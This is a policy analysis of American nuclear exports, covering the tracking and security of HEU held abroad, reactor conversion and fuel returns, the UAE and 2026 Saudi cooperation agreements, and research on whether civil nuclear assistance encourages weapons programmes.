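Under the early agreements, the United States leased HEU to most research reactors, required them to return the used fuel, and applied its own safeguards. After it ratified the NPT, it left safeguards to the IAEA and stopped requiring the fuel's return. One international inspectorate made more sense than a dozen suppliers each sending inspectors to the same reactor. But IAEA inspectors check that none of a country's nuclear material is missing; they don't record which of it is American. The agency also keeps its inventory figures confidential, so the United States couldn't get from it the information that American safeguards had provided.

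The IAEA also doesn't routinely check whether a site has good locks and guards. Governments treat the protection of nuclear sites as a national responsibility, partly because it involves secrets about threats and defences. GAO read all 27 American nuclear agreements then in force and found that most allowed the two sides to consult about security, but none gave the United States a right to verify it.

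The agreements are also reciprocal, so the United States would probably have had to accept the same inspections it demanded. Energy Department officials gave GAO the example of Australia, which exports uranium to American power companies. If both countries had to report on each site, Australia would report on a few facilities and the United States on hundreds.

The United States also did not fully use a right it had. Nearly all the agreements let it ask for an inventory, but it did so every year with only five partners, and only one of those five gave figures for each site. Japan's annual report ran to 69 pages, while Euratom's covered 27 countries in one. Australia, by contrast, compares its records with every partner each year and reports the results to its parliament.

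GAO recommended an inventory of American HEU and separated plutonium abroad. The Energy Department, the State Department and the NRC objected that this was impractical and unwarranted, and that IAEA safeguards already helped keep track of the material. The Energy Department finished an HEU inventory in June 2013, less than two years later, and counted more than 13,000 kilograms still abroad, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015). That is about twice the NRC's figure, probably in large part because the inventory covered other civilian uses as well as research reactors. By 2015 there was still no such inventory for plutonium.

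### What visiting teams found

Since 1974, American teams have visited foreign sites, with the host's permission, to check how well the sites protect American nuclear material. The teams compare each site with the IAEA's voluntary guidelines, which call for measures such as vaults, fences, alarms and trained guards. The strictest measures apply to Category I material, such as fresh highly enriched uranium (HEU) containing at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235.

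The teams made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. Sites met the guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other seven are unknown, because the team could not assess the site or the paperwork was missing. Sites therefore passed on 49 percent of all visits, or 56 percent of those with a known result. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for all foreign sites, because the teams gave priority to sites with the most dangerous material and sites with earlier problems.

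GAO found worse problems with follow-up. After 13 of the 21 failed visits, the United States took at least five years to send another team. Officials aimed to visit every country with Category I material once every five years, but GAO estimated that they had missed this target for 21 countries and met it for two. Teams had never visited 12 facilities that had received Category I amounts of HEU. The State Department replied that no country had refused a visit that the United States had requested under the agreements, which suggests that officials often hadn't requested visits.

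The visits could be useful when they happened. At one site, a team recommended fences, sensors and vehicle barriers, and GAO staff later saw an armed guard and workers building a 12-foot fence. But at another, the supervisor objected that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation.

Results later improved. Between April 2009 and March 2015, 32 of 43 sites met the guidelines when a team first assessed them. But GAO identified 11 sites that no American team had visited for at least 20 years, and these held almost 3,600 kilograms of American HEU.

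### Converting the reactors

In 1978 the United States started a programme to develop low-enriched fuel for research reactors. The main difficulty is making the fuel dense enough. A kilogram of uranium at 93 percent enrichment contains almost five times as much uranium-235 as a kilogram at just under 20 percent. To keep the same amount of uranium-235 in the core, engineers have to fit almost five times as much uranium into the same space, in a form that can withstand years of radiation.

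A law Congress passed in 1992 lets the NRC license HEU exports for reactor fuel only if no less-enriched fuel works in the reactor, the owner promises to switch when one does, and the United States is actively developing such a fuel. The United States exported no HEU for research reactors from 1993 to 1997, although smaller shipments later resumed, mainly for making medical isotopes.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that runs the programme, recently converted a test facility at Kyoto University. NNSA counts it as the 111th facility worldwide to switch fuel or shut down. That total may overstate the programme's effect somewhat, because some of the closed reactors might have shut anyway. In 2016 the National Academies found that 74 civilian research reactors still used HEU or planned to.

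Many of the remaining reactors are the hardest to convert. According to NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*, no approved low-enriched fuel suits their unusual designs and performance requirements. In its 2009 budget request, NNSA expected to finish converting the high-performance reactors by 2018, but by 2014 the date had slipped to 2035. The Department of Energy (2025) still included conversions and shutdowns in its budget request for fiscal 2026.

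### Taking the fuel back

A converted reactor still has its old fuel, and its owner is more likely to cooperate if someone will take that fuel away. The United States continued to accept some used fuel after it stopped requiring returns. That policy lapsed for HEU in 1988, and the government needed an environmental review to renew it. Less than one kilogram came back from 1990 to 1993. The United States resumed the offer in 1996, and the Department of Energy's *Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Fact Sheet* (1996) justified this as support for eliminating HEU from civilian commerce.

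These returns are voluntary. As of 2011, the United States had never used its right to demand material back. The law does not require that right to apply when a reactor closes, changes fuel or fails a security check, so the right would not have helped in most of these cases.

Recovery has been expensive. Between April 2009 and December 2013, the Energy Department spent $531 million to remove or dispose of 1,616 kilograms of HEU and plutonium, or about $330,000 a kilogram. It then planned to spend $517 million on another 1,029 kilograms by the end of 2019, or about $500,000 a kilogram. Both totals include material that other countries, especially the Soviet Union, had supplied. The United States pays for returns from poorer countries and charges richer ones a fee.

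The United States also refuses to take back some of the uranium it exported, because American sites can accept only fuel they can store or process. In 2011 officials said 12,400 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms abroad was not eligible for return. Over 10,000 kilograms of this was in unusual fuels from reactors in Germany, France and Japan, and officials thought those countries were guarding it adequately.

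Removals have continued. Britain finished sending 700 kilograms of surplus HEU to the United States in 2019, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *U.K. Sends 700 KG of HEU to U.S* (2019). Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) reported in May that American, Venezuelan and IAEA staff had removed the last of Venezuela's HEU, in a shipment of about 13.5 kilograms of uranium. It came from a reactor that was built under Atoms for Peace and shut in 1991. Most of the reactor's used fuel left in 1999, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), but the rest, which included British as well as American fuel, stayed for another 27 years.

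Thousands of kilograms of American HEU almost certainly remain abroad in 2026. If removals since the 2013 inventory have gone roughly as planned, the total could be over 10,000 kilograms, unless the owners have diluted or used up much of it.

### Terms agreed before and after delivery

A seller of uranium or AI chips has the most leverage before delivery. GAO found that American teams had recently secured visits when a country had an application pending for more fuel. After delivery, the United States had to offer something else. One country turned down American help with security at a research reactor for nine years, and two others refused such help until the United States had reached agreements with them on other nuclear matters. Three countries had received their material before the 1978 law and had never made the same security commitments. In those countries, American teams had not visited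 some sites for decades or did not know how well the sites were protected.

Stricter terms at the start would have had drawbacks too. Buyers would have wanted similar rights over American sites, and the State Department warned GAO that tougher access terms could lose sales. These drawbacks would probably have been smallest in the 1960s, when the United States was the largest supplier of HEU. It later negotiated better access even with India, in the arrangements that followed the two countries' 2008 agreement.

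Good terms also work only if the exporter uses them. The United States at first required the return of leased fuel but later dropped the requirement, and for decades it seldom asked for the inventories its agreements entitled it to. A return clause also achieves little if the exporter has nowhere to put the returned fuel.

The HEU exports provide the best evidence for settling these matters early. In 1982 the NRC began to review more rigorously how much HEU each foreign reactor needed and already had, and applicants began to give more detail about stocks, schedules and waste. The NRC reports that it has had much less trouble tracing these later exports. But by the end of 1982, 88 percent of the exported HEU had already left the country.

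## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: strict terms and their relaxation

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, before it had built any reactors. Saudi Arabia refused for over a decade to do the same, and in July 2026 it signed an agreement that keeps both options open. On 8 December the Senate narrowly declined to block that agreement, which was due to take effect six days later.

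### Why a buyer of Korean reactors needed an American agreement

The UAE wanted four APR1400 power reactors from South Korea. The Korean design used American technology, and South Korea's agreement with the United States required it to get American consent before transferring that technology. Lovering points out that the UAE could otherwise have bought the reactors without American involvement or conditions.

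The rule on onward transfer thus let the United States set terms for a sale between two other countries, decades after it had shared the technology. This works only where the seller's design derives from American technology, so the rule would have given the United States no say over the sale of a Russian reactor.

In return for its agreement with the United States, the UAE renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing and accepted the Additional Protocol, terms now known as the gold standard. The UAE gave up little in the short term, since it had no fuel plants to close and could buy fuel abroad. PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn* notes that the UAE built its Barakah power station with South Korean help and did not seek enrichment.

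According to Lovering, the UAE accepted the terms on the understanding that the United States would not give any other country in the Middle East a more lenient agreement. A clause on equal terms supports this account, since it lets the UAE ask the United States to consult about amending their agreement if a neighbour gets a better deal. The clause doesn't automatically release the UAE from its promises, because the two governments would still have to agree on new terms. But it gave American negotiators a reason to hold firm with Saudi Arabia, since they might have to offer the UAE any concession they made.

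Only two of 26 agreements meet the gold standard, so Menton thinks supporters of the Saudi deal have a valid point when they call the standard a misleading yardstick.

Saudi Arabia is not unusual in declining to renounce enrichment, but it is very unusual in refusing the wider inspections under the Additional Protocol. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that opposes the deal, counts 51 countries with both a 123 agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and only two with the agreement but not the protocol (*Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards*, 2026). There are more countries than agreements because a single agreement covers all of Euratom. The two exceptions are presumably Argentina and Brazil, which concluded their agreements shortly after the protocol was written and already had a joint system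 for accounting for nuclear material.

### A two-year study on enrichment

The Saudi agreement, which Congress published as House Document 119-191, runs for 30 years and allows the United States to supply reactors, equipment and low-enriched uranium. Saudi Arabia may not use them for military purposes, and it needs American approval to transfer them or to reprocess used fuel. Most of these terms follow from the nine criteria in section 123.

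The terms on enrichment are much less usual. Under the central sentence, quoted by the Arms Control Association, uranium from the United States, or from equipment it supplied, "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study. (Conversion turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges spin.) The study will start when the agreement takes effect and last two years. Officials will examine whether enrichment makes commercial sense, which technologies the United States could develop at home and then use in Saudi Arabia, how well the IAEA could safeguard them and how much they would add to the risk of proliferation. The two governments will then consult about transferring the technology.

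Any Saudi plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 percent. The limit could rise to 20 percent after a second study, for fuel that some advanced and small modular reactors need. That would bring the uranium much closer to weapons grade. Iran used the Tehran research reactor to justify enriching to 20 percent, and Saudi Arabia could use small modular reactors in a similar way, but with American agreement.

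President Trump has described the deal differently, writing on social media that "There will be no enrichment of material!" Menton notes that the text neither obliges the United States to supply sensitive technology nor authorises the transfer of restricted data, which presumably includes enrichment technology. Every partner can ask for consent to enrich, and Washington can refuse, so on a strict reading Saudi Arabia has gained only a study and a procedure.

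The procedure still matters, though. South Korea's 2015 agreement similarly allowed a joint commission to approve enrichment to below 20 percent, and the United States backed South Korean enrichment ten years later. Refusing a partner after a two-year joint study will also be more awkward than refusing at the start. Menton finds the concessions gratuitous for a country whose nuclear programme has barely begun.

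The terms that apply if the study concludes against enrichment may matter even more. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia could then enrich on its own or with another foreign partner after ten years. The published text contains no such term, but it may be in one of two side letters that the administration has kept classified. If the report is right, Saudi Arabia has accepted a temporary version of the UAE's commitment not to enrich, and the restriction would end with about twenty years of the agreement still to run.

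### An American plant on Saudi soil

Press reports describe a possible "black box" enrichment plant, which Americans would build and operate while keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even as a black box. FDD notes that the agreement itself contains no black-box terms, so the two governments would have to negotiate them separately.

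Building such a plant would be much safer than handing over centrifuge designs, which Iran obtained from the Khan network and copied. But the Arms Control Association sees several ways for knowledge to leak. Saudi officials would take part in the study, the Saudi nuclear regulator might need technical details to license the plant, and the government would have to describe it to the IAEA.

Saudi Arabia could also seize the plant after a break with the United States. Senator Jeff Merkley, who led the effort to block the agreement, asked what would happen in 10 or 20 years if the Saudis "change their leadership", according to Dominican Republic Post's *What happens next as Senate votes not to block US-Saudi nuclear deal?* (2026), a reprinted Al Jazeera report. In Iran, the obvious precedent, the revolutionary government inherited a small research reactor with a few kilograms of HEU, whereas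 a hostile Saudi government would inherit a working enrichment plant. That government might struggle to run the plant for long without American operators and spare parts, but its engineers could take the machines apart and study them.

It is also unclear who would supply the technology. The United States cannot enrich enough uranium for its own needs, and it must stop importing Russian reactor fuel after 2028. A Saudi plant would compete for scarce equipment and expertise, which gives the United States a practical reason to go slowly.

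### Inspections at covered sites only

Saudi Arabia was slow to accept even ordinary safeguards. For years it relied on a Small Quantities Protocol, which exempts countries with little or no nuclear material from most routine inspections. It kept this arrangement while an Argentine company worked on a research reactor there, and moved to full comprehensive safeguards in 2024. The reactor is complete but has no fuel.

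The United States negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol. The IAEA would carry it out, and its board must approve it before any nuclear cooperation begins. Saudi Arabia would have to give the agency a list of "covered sites", describe each building there, report relevant research, manufacturing and imports, and provide a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. This information would be due within 180 days and updated yearly. Inspectors could visit a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there, the same notice periods as in the Additional Protocol. They could also take environmental samples.

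The arrangement's weakness is that it applies only to "covered" sites. All enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication and reprocessing under the American agreement must take place at these sites, but work that Saudi Arabia does alone or with another supplier falls outside the arrangement. Ordinary comprehensive safeguards would still apply to nuclear material at those other plants, but inspectors would lack the extra access to places such as centrifuge workshops. Uranium mining and milling by Saudi Arabia alone also appear to fall outside the arrangement.

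The agreement also does not appear to let inspectors ask to see an undeclared site. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question unanswered, the United States and Saudi Arabia must consult the IAEA "without delay", but Saudi Arabia does not have to open another location.

| Term | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible with American consent after a joint study, to 5 percent at first and perhaps 20 percent later |
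| Reprocessing | Renounced | Requires American approval |
| Extra IAEA access | Additional Protocol, which extends to undeclared locations | Short-notice visits to covered sites |

The administration's proliferation assessment describes the arrangement as giving "added confidence" against diversion, the removal of material from a known plant. This is a real benefit, since the most sensitive American-supplied sites would get closer inspection than comprehensive safeguards provide. But more frequent visits to known plants would not reveal a secret one, such as the enrichment plant Iran built at Natanz.

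The arrangement also fits poorly with rules that the United States promoted. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that members should supply enrichment technology only to countries that have an Additional Protocol or, until they do, other suitable IAEA arrangements such as a regional accounting system. The group's guidelines are not binding, and American officials could argue that the bilateral agreement qualifies as a suitable arrangement. The proliferation assessment does not address the issue.

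### The promised role for American companies

The administration makes a commercial case for the agreement, arguing that it puts American firms at the centre of the Saudi programme. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises a "multi-billion-dollar partnership" that will create American jobs and strengthen non-proliferation standards. PBS's *Critics warn U.S. nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia could fuel proliferation* describes it as a deal exclusively for American companies.

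The published text is looser than that. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "Qualified Suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. A company can qualify by holding or seeking a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or by having funding or authorisation from the Energy Department. But the two governments can agree in writing to add any other company, including a foreign one. One of the classified letters reportedly contains more about exclusivity.

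Saudi Arabia had already asked Russia's Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO to bid on its first two large reactors. None of the four companies is American. If KEPCO offers the same design that it sold to the UAE, it will need American consent again, so the United States could gain some influence even without an American sale. The agreement's effect on the other three bids is unclear.

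Before the signing, Sharon Squassoni wrote in *Saudi Arabia’s Gilded Nuclear Sweetheart Deal* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that the Saudi promise to treat American companies as "partners of choice" was unenforceable. She compared it with the 2008 agreement with India, which has not yet led to the sale of an American reactor. A 123 agreement removes a legal obstacle to trade, but a buyer still has to choose an American reactor, finance it and find a company able to build it.

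### How the agreement got through Congress

Congress had tried to make the Additional Protocol a normal requirement. The 2020 defence authorisation act requires a president who wants an agreement without the protocol to first send Congress a report explaining how the agreement would serve American security without contributing to the spread of nuclear weapons. The administration sent its report in November 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium under proposed US deal* quotes the administration's complaint about "failed policies of inaction and indecision" that had helped America's competitors.

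Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart signed it two days later. The President's letter transmitting it to Congress is dated 24 August, and the Congressional Record noted the documents on 27 August. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) says Congress received the agreement on 24 July, which is probably a slip for 24 August.

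The timing mattered because the 90-day review restarts if a Congress ends before it is complete. If the administration had submitted the agreement about three weeks later, the review would probably have restarted in the new Congress, where Democrats had won both chambers in the November midterm elections.

Many of the objections were bipartisan. After the two countries announced their framework in November 2025, Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Jeanne Shaheen, its senior Democrat, both said an agreement should meet the gold standard. Risch later became a leading defender of an agreement that does not meet it. Members also complained about secrecy. Congressman Brad Sherman objected that the classified portion included a blank page labelled "to be filled in later" and argued that Congress had therefore not received the whole agreement.

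On 8 December a motion to take up Merkley's resolution of disapproval failed by 50 votes to 49. *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that the Republicans Susan Collins, John Kennedy and Rand Paul voted with every Democrat present. Chris Murphy, a Democrat recovering from a stroke, was absent. His vote would have produced a tie, which is not enough to carry a motion. If the Senate had passed the resolution, it would still have had to pass the House and overcome any veto.

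The vote left the agreement on course to take effect on 14 December, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026). Nuclear trade will not start immediately, because the IAEA's board still has to approve the safeguards agreement and major exports will need their own licences.

Trump has added a political condition too. On 23 July he wrote that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The published agreement doesn't mention this condition, which Saudi Arabia has long opposed, but an administration official repeated it on the day of the Senate vote. The administration could enforce it by withholding licences or delaying the enrichment study.

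The Democratic sponsors plan to return to the issue when their party takes control of Congress in January. They could try to make export licences depend on Saudi acceptance of the Additional Protocol, much as Congress once attached conditions to nuclear trade with China. Trump could veto such a law, so hearings and control over budgets may be more useful to them.

### Would Saudi Arabia have turned to Russia or China?

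Risch told the Senate that Saudi Arabia would get the technology from China if it could not get it from the United States. "We want them to do this with us," he said. This argument is strong for reactors. American firms once dominated the export market, but their industry stagnated in the 1980s and 1990s. In Lovering's data on exported reactor capacity, Russia is well ahead today, especially in countries building their first reactors. A Saudi official said in 2019 that the kingdom didn't really need to work with the United States.

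Supplying nuclear technology can also give a country influence over the buyer. Lovering gives the example of Argentina. In 1978 the United States warned Argentina that cooperation would end unless it dropped its reprocessing plans, which it eventually did. A supplier that has already lost the sale cannot make such a threat. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official quoted in ZNetwork's *A Deal Without Safeguards*, thinks the agreement could deny Russia and China a strategically important role, but warns that it could increase proliferation risks without adequate limits on enrichment.

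But competition over reactors does not mean the United States had to offer a path to enrichment. FDD finds no public evidence that Russia or China offered Saudi Arabia enrichment or conversion technology. Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime, so it would lose fuel sales by helping a customer make its own. Russia and China also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They may become more willing to offer such technology now that the United States has considered doing so.

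Pakistan is a more worrying alternative. It has its own enrichment programme and does not belong to the suppliers' group, and its defence minister has said that its nuclear programme "will be made available" to Saudi Arabia if needed. JINSA's *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race* reports the nuclear analyst David Albright's view that American cooperation might be better than Saudi cooperation with a partner like Pakistan, but calls him too optimistic. Albright's argument is the best one for the enrichment terms, provided the United States gets control over Saudi enrichment in return. The safeguards agreement does not provide that control over a separate Pakistani-supplied plant, and any promise not to build one would be in the classified letters.

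### What other partners could now ask for

The UAE has the clearest grounds for asking for better terms, because of its equal-terms clause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* also raises the possibility that the Emiratis will ask. Even if the UAE decides that it has no use for enrichment, it could use the clause to bargain for something else. It already has other favours from Washington. Gavito (2026), in *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, points out that the US recently loosened controls on the UAE's imports of advanced technology, a category that includes AI chips.

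Turkey and Egypt could seek similar capabilities, and FDD faults the administration's assessment for not considering this. South Koreans have already cited the Saudi agreement to support their own case for enrichment.

The effect on Iran could be more serious. Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The United States wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years and would need strong inspections to account for Iran's missing uranium. Iran has long objected to restrictions that do not apply to others, and it can now point out that its main rival may enrich uranium without accepting the Additional Protocol. American negotiators can answer that Iran broke its safeguards obligations and Saudi Arabia has not. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it does not explain why Saudi Arabia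 should be exempt from inspections that 144 other states accept.

Future buyers may also conclude that they can get better terms by holding out, as India did before its 2008 exemption. Saudi Arabia waited and got looser terms than the strict ones the UAE had accepted early on. But waiting also meant delay. The UAE has built four power reactors since 2009, and Saudi Arabia has yet to start its first.

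## What comparisons across countries show about exports and weapons programmes

India, Iran, Taiwan and South Korea are well documented because each built a bomb or alarmed the United States by moving towards one. Many other countries bought reactors and never tried to build a bomb. To learn whether exports make weapons programmes more likely, researchers have to compare countries that got help with countries that didn't. Help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design seems to raise the risk a lot. The evidence on ordinary civil help is mixed, and power reactors seem to make little difference.

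### Ordinary civil help

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor.

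In an earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), Fuhrmann explains how this could happen without the buyer planning it. Civil nuclear assistance trains scientists and creates a nuclear bureaucracy, which makes a bomb look more feasible and gives some officials a professional interest in exploring one.

An agreement is only a rough measure of how much nuclear help a country received. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2017) notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

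Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar pattern in 2014 for technical aid from the IAEA. According to Miller's summary, countries that received IAEA help with the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. But governments request this aid themselves, and a government considering a bomb has an obvious reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle.

In a footnote to *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig reports a different result for reactors. Countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were less likely to get nuclear weapons. In some versions of the test the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. He suggests that the NPT's bargain of civil technology for giving up weapons may be working.

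Kroenig was also among the four critics who responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), which includes Fuhrmann's reply. The two men's 2009 results can both be right, because Fuhrmann counted how many agreements a country had, while Kroenig, in his footnote, considered only whether it ever got help with a reactor. Most countries that import a reactor may stop there, while the few that sign many agreements may include some that want a bomb. In that case, the agreements could be a sign of interest in weapons rather than a cause of it.

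### Help with enrichment, reprocessing and bomb design

Kroenig's main finding is about "sensitive" assistance, which he defines as help with designing or building a bomb, the supply of significant quantities of bomb-grade material, or help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Twelve countries received at least one of these between 1945 and 2000. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

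Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the chance that a country without the bomb will get it in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, military rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, type of government and trade, he found that sensitive help raised that chance by 711 percent, making it about eight times as high.

Recipients may have wanted weapons more than other countries did, so Kroenig repeated the comparison among only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes. The risk was still more than four times as high for those that received sensitive help. When he instead compared recipients with the most similar non-recipients, the recipients' risk was about thirteen times as high.

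These estimates range widely and call for caution, because they all depend on three countries. Kroenig's result held when he dropped any one of the three, but it was no longer statistically significant when he dropped any two. Six of the nine countries that got the bomb by 2000 did so without any help that he counts as sensitive.

His yes-or-no measure doesn't reflect the large differences in how much help countries got. He counts Egypt as a recipient because of French reprocessing assistance in 1980, yet he also cites it as a country that failed because it couldn't find enough foreign help.

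The individual histories are more convincing than the percentages. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble a bomb. Iraq got much less help and spent billions of dollars on several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 without producing a weapon. But Miller thinks Iraq was probably a few years from a bomb when the Gulf War ended its programme, so sensitive help may mainly save time.

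### Power reactors and the pressure that comes with them

Miller's study was narrower than Fuhrmann's, covering only reactors that generate electricity. His data run from 1954 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. His percentages imply 15 new weapons programmes in about 6,200 observations. Four of the 15 began in countries with a power reactor operating or under construction, and only one of those four began where a reactor was already operating.

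The annual chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.51 percent for countries with a reactor operating or under construction and 0.20 percent for other countries. If only operating reactors count, countries with a reactor had the lower chance, at 0.17 percent compared with 0.25 percent for those without.

Countries that build nuclear power stations also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. After Miller controlled for this, countries with a reactor in operation or under construction had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven. In seven of his nine main models, nuclear power programmes were associated with slightly lower odds.

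With so few cases, a single country can greatly affect the results. Iran counts as having a power programme because construction began at Bushehr in 1975, but work there had stopped by the time the weapons programme began during the Iran-Iraq War. Leaving Iran out noticeably weakens even the simple link between reactors and weapons. The figures make a very strong effect unlikely, but a modest one could easily go undetected.

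Miller also checked whether power programmes helped countries that had already decided to seek a bomb. Four of the nine countries with a power programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. Counting North Korea as having a power programme would change these figures to five of ten and two of seven, although a foreign consortium had worked on its power reactor only briefly.

Miller argues that power stations don't make more difference to weapons programmes, despite the skills and plutonium they provide, because they also attract attention and make a country easier to punish. He used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of assessments where the country had a power programme, and in 52 percent where it didn't. But the share of accurate assessments was only slightly higher with a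 power programme, at about 37 percent compared with 33 percent, because analysts mostly replaced underestimates with overestimates. Declassified assessments may also be unrepresentative.

Countries seeking nuclear weapons faced American sanctions in 29 percent of the years when they had a nuclear power programme and 9 percent of the years when they didn't. These sanctions can be expensive because few countries make reactor fuel. In 2017, 31 countries had operating power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

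Sweden is an example of how civil trade can restrain a government. It started its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and making weapons plutonium with that water would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. Officials also found that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper, but these came with inspections. Sweden had other reasons for not building a bomb, including domestic ones, but its growing dependence on American supply meant it had more to lose by pursuing one.

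Miller also describes a 1977 meeting about American demands, which is better evidence on Taiwan than the timing of its concessions. Most of the Taiwanese officials there thought they had to accept. They expected nuclear power to produce half of the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. Military protection still mattered, but fuel was one of the reasons they discussed.

### Why the studies disagree

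Governments that want a bomb may seek civil nuclear help for that reason, which can make exports look dangerous even if they have no effect. Suppose 10 of 100 countries want a bomb, and 8 of those 10 and 36 of the other 90 sign civil agreements. Then 8 of the 44 signers (18 percent) want a bomb, compared with 2 of the 56 non-signers (under 4 percent). The rate is five times as high among signers, even though the agreements did not change whether any country wanted a bomb.

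Suppliers' choices add to the problem. Fuhrmann found in his dissertation that countries already pursuing weapons were more likely to receive civil nuclear technology. Suppliers also favoured allies and countries with which they shared an enemy. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), he again found that these strategic motives explained civil nuclear exports much better than concern about proliferation did. A country with a dangerous neighbour may therefore both get more nuclear help and have more reason to want a bomb.

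The bias can also go the other way. Countries with power programmes were more likely to have nuclear-armed allies, so some may have felt safe enough not to seek weapons. Suppliers might also refuse to sell reactors to the countries most likely to misuse them. Miller found little sign that this was common, and identified only one case, Libya, in which outsiders prevented construction.

Researchers can control for wealth, rivalries and alliances, but not directly for what a leader secretly wants. Miller looked at whether a weapons programme began the year after each observation, so that the reactor had to come first. This helps only a little, because a government can plan many years in advance to use a civil programme for weapons. The small number of cases also makes causes harder to identify. Researchers have proposed more than thirty statistically significant predictors of proliferation,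 and some are probably due to chance.

The studies also disagree because they count different things as help, and India is the clearest example. Fuhrmann's broad measure includes India's civil agreements with Canada and the United States. Kroenig excludes research reactors, so he counts India as having got the bomb without sensitive foreign help, although its plutonium came from an imported research reactor. Miller counts India as having a power programme because of power stations such as Tarapur, which did not supply the plutonium.

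None of these definitions is simply wrong. Kroenig's is useful for deciding whether to sell an enrichment plant, and Miller's for deciding whether to sell a power station. Neither helps much in deciding whether to sell a large research reactor with heavy water, the kind of export that went wrong in India.

The main tests in these studies don't count developing enrichment or reprocessing facilities as proliferation, but such facilities leave a country much closer to a bomb if its government later decides to build one. Miller notes that 21 countries have developed them without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of those countries had power programmes.

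### Material, facilities and knowledge

Exports can help a weapons programme by providing material, facilities or knowledge, and these call for different controls.

Material that is already suitable for a bomb is the most direct help a supplier can give a weapons programme. In the early 1980s China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few weapons. The United States exported far more to research reactors, with no known diversion. Material also runs out, so a supplier can often put pressure on the buyer by withholding the next delivery.

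Nuclear facilities keep producing after the supplier has left. Dimona and CIRUS could make plutonium year after year, and a reprocessing plant lets a country extract the plutonium from its own spent fuel. This is probably why Kroenig estimates such a large effect for sensitive assistance, and why American officials tried so hard to keep reprocessing plants out of South Korea and Taiwan.

Knowledge is harder to trace, as South Africa shows. According to *Into the Cold War*, the United States had agreed even before Atoms for Peace to buy South African uranium without safeguards, in return for scientific and technical collaboration. The United States later supplied the SAFARI-1 research reactor, provided enriched fuel until 1976 and trained South African scientists. The reactor was under international safeguards from 1965.

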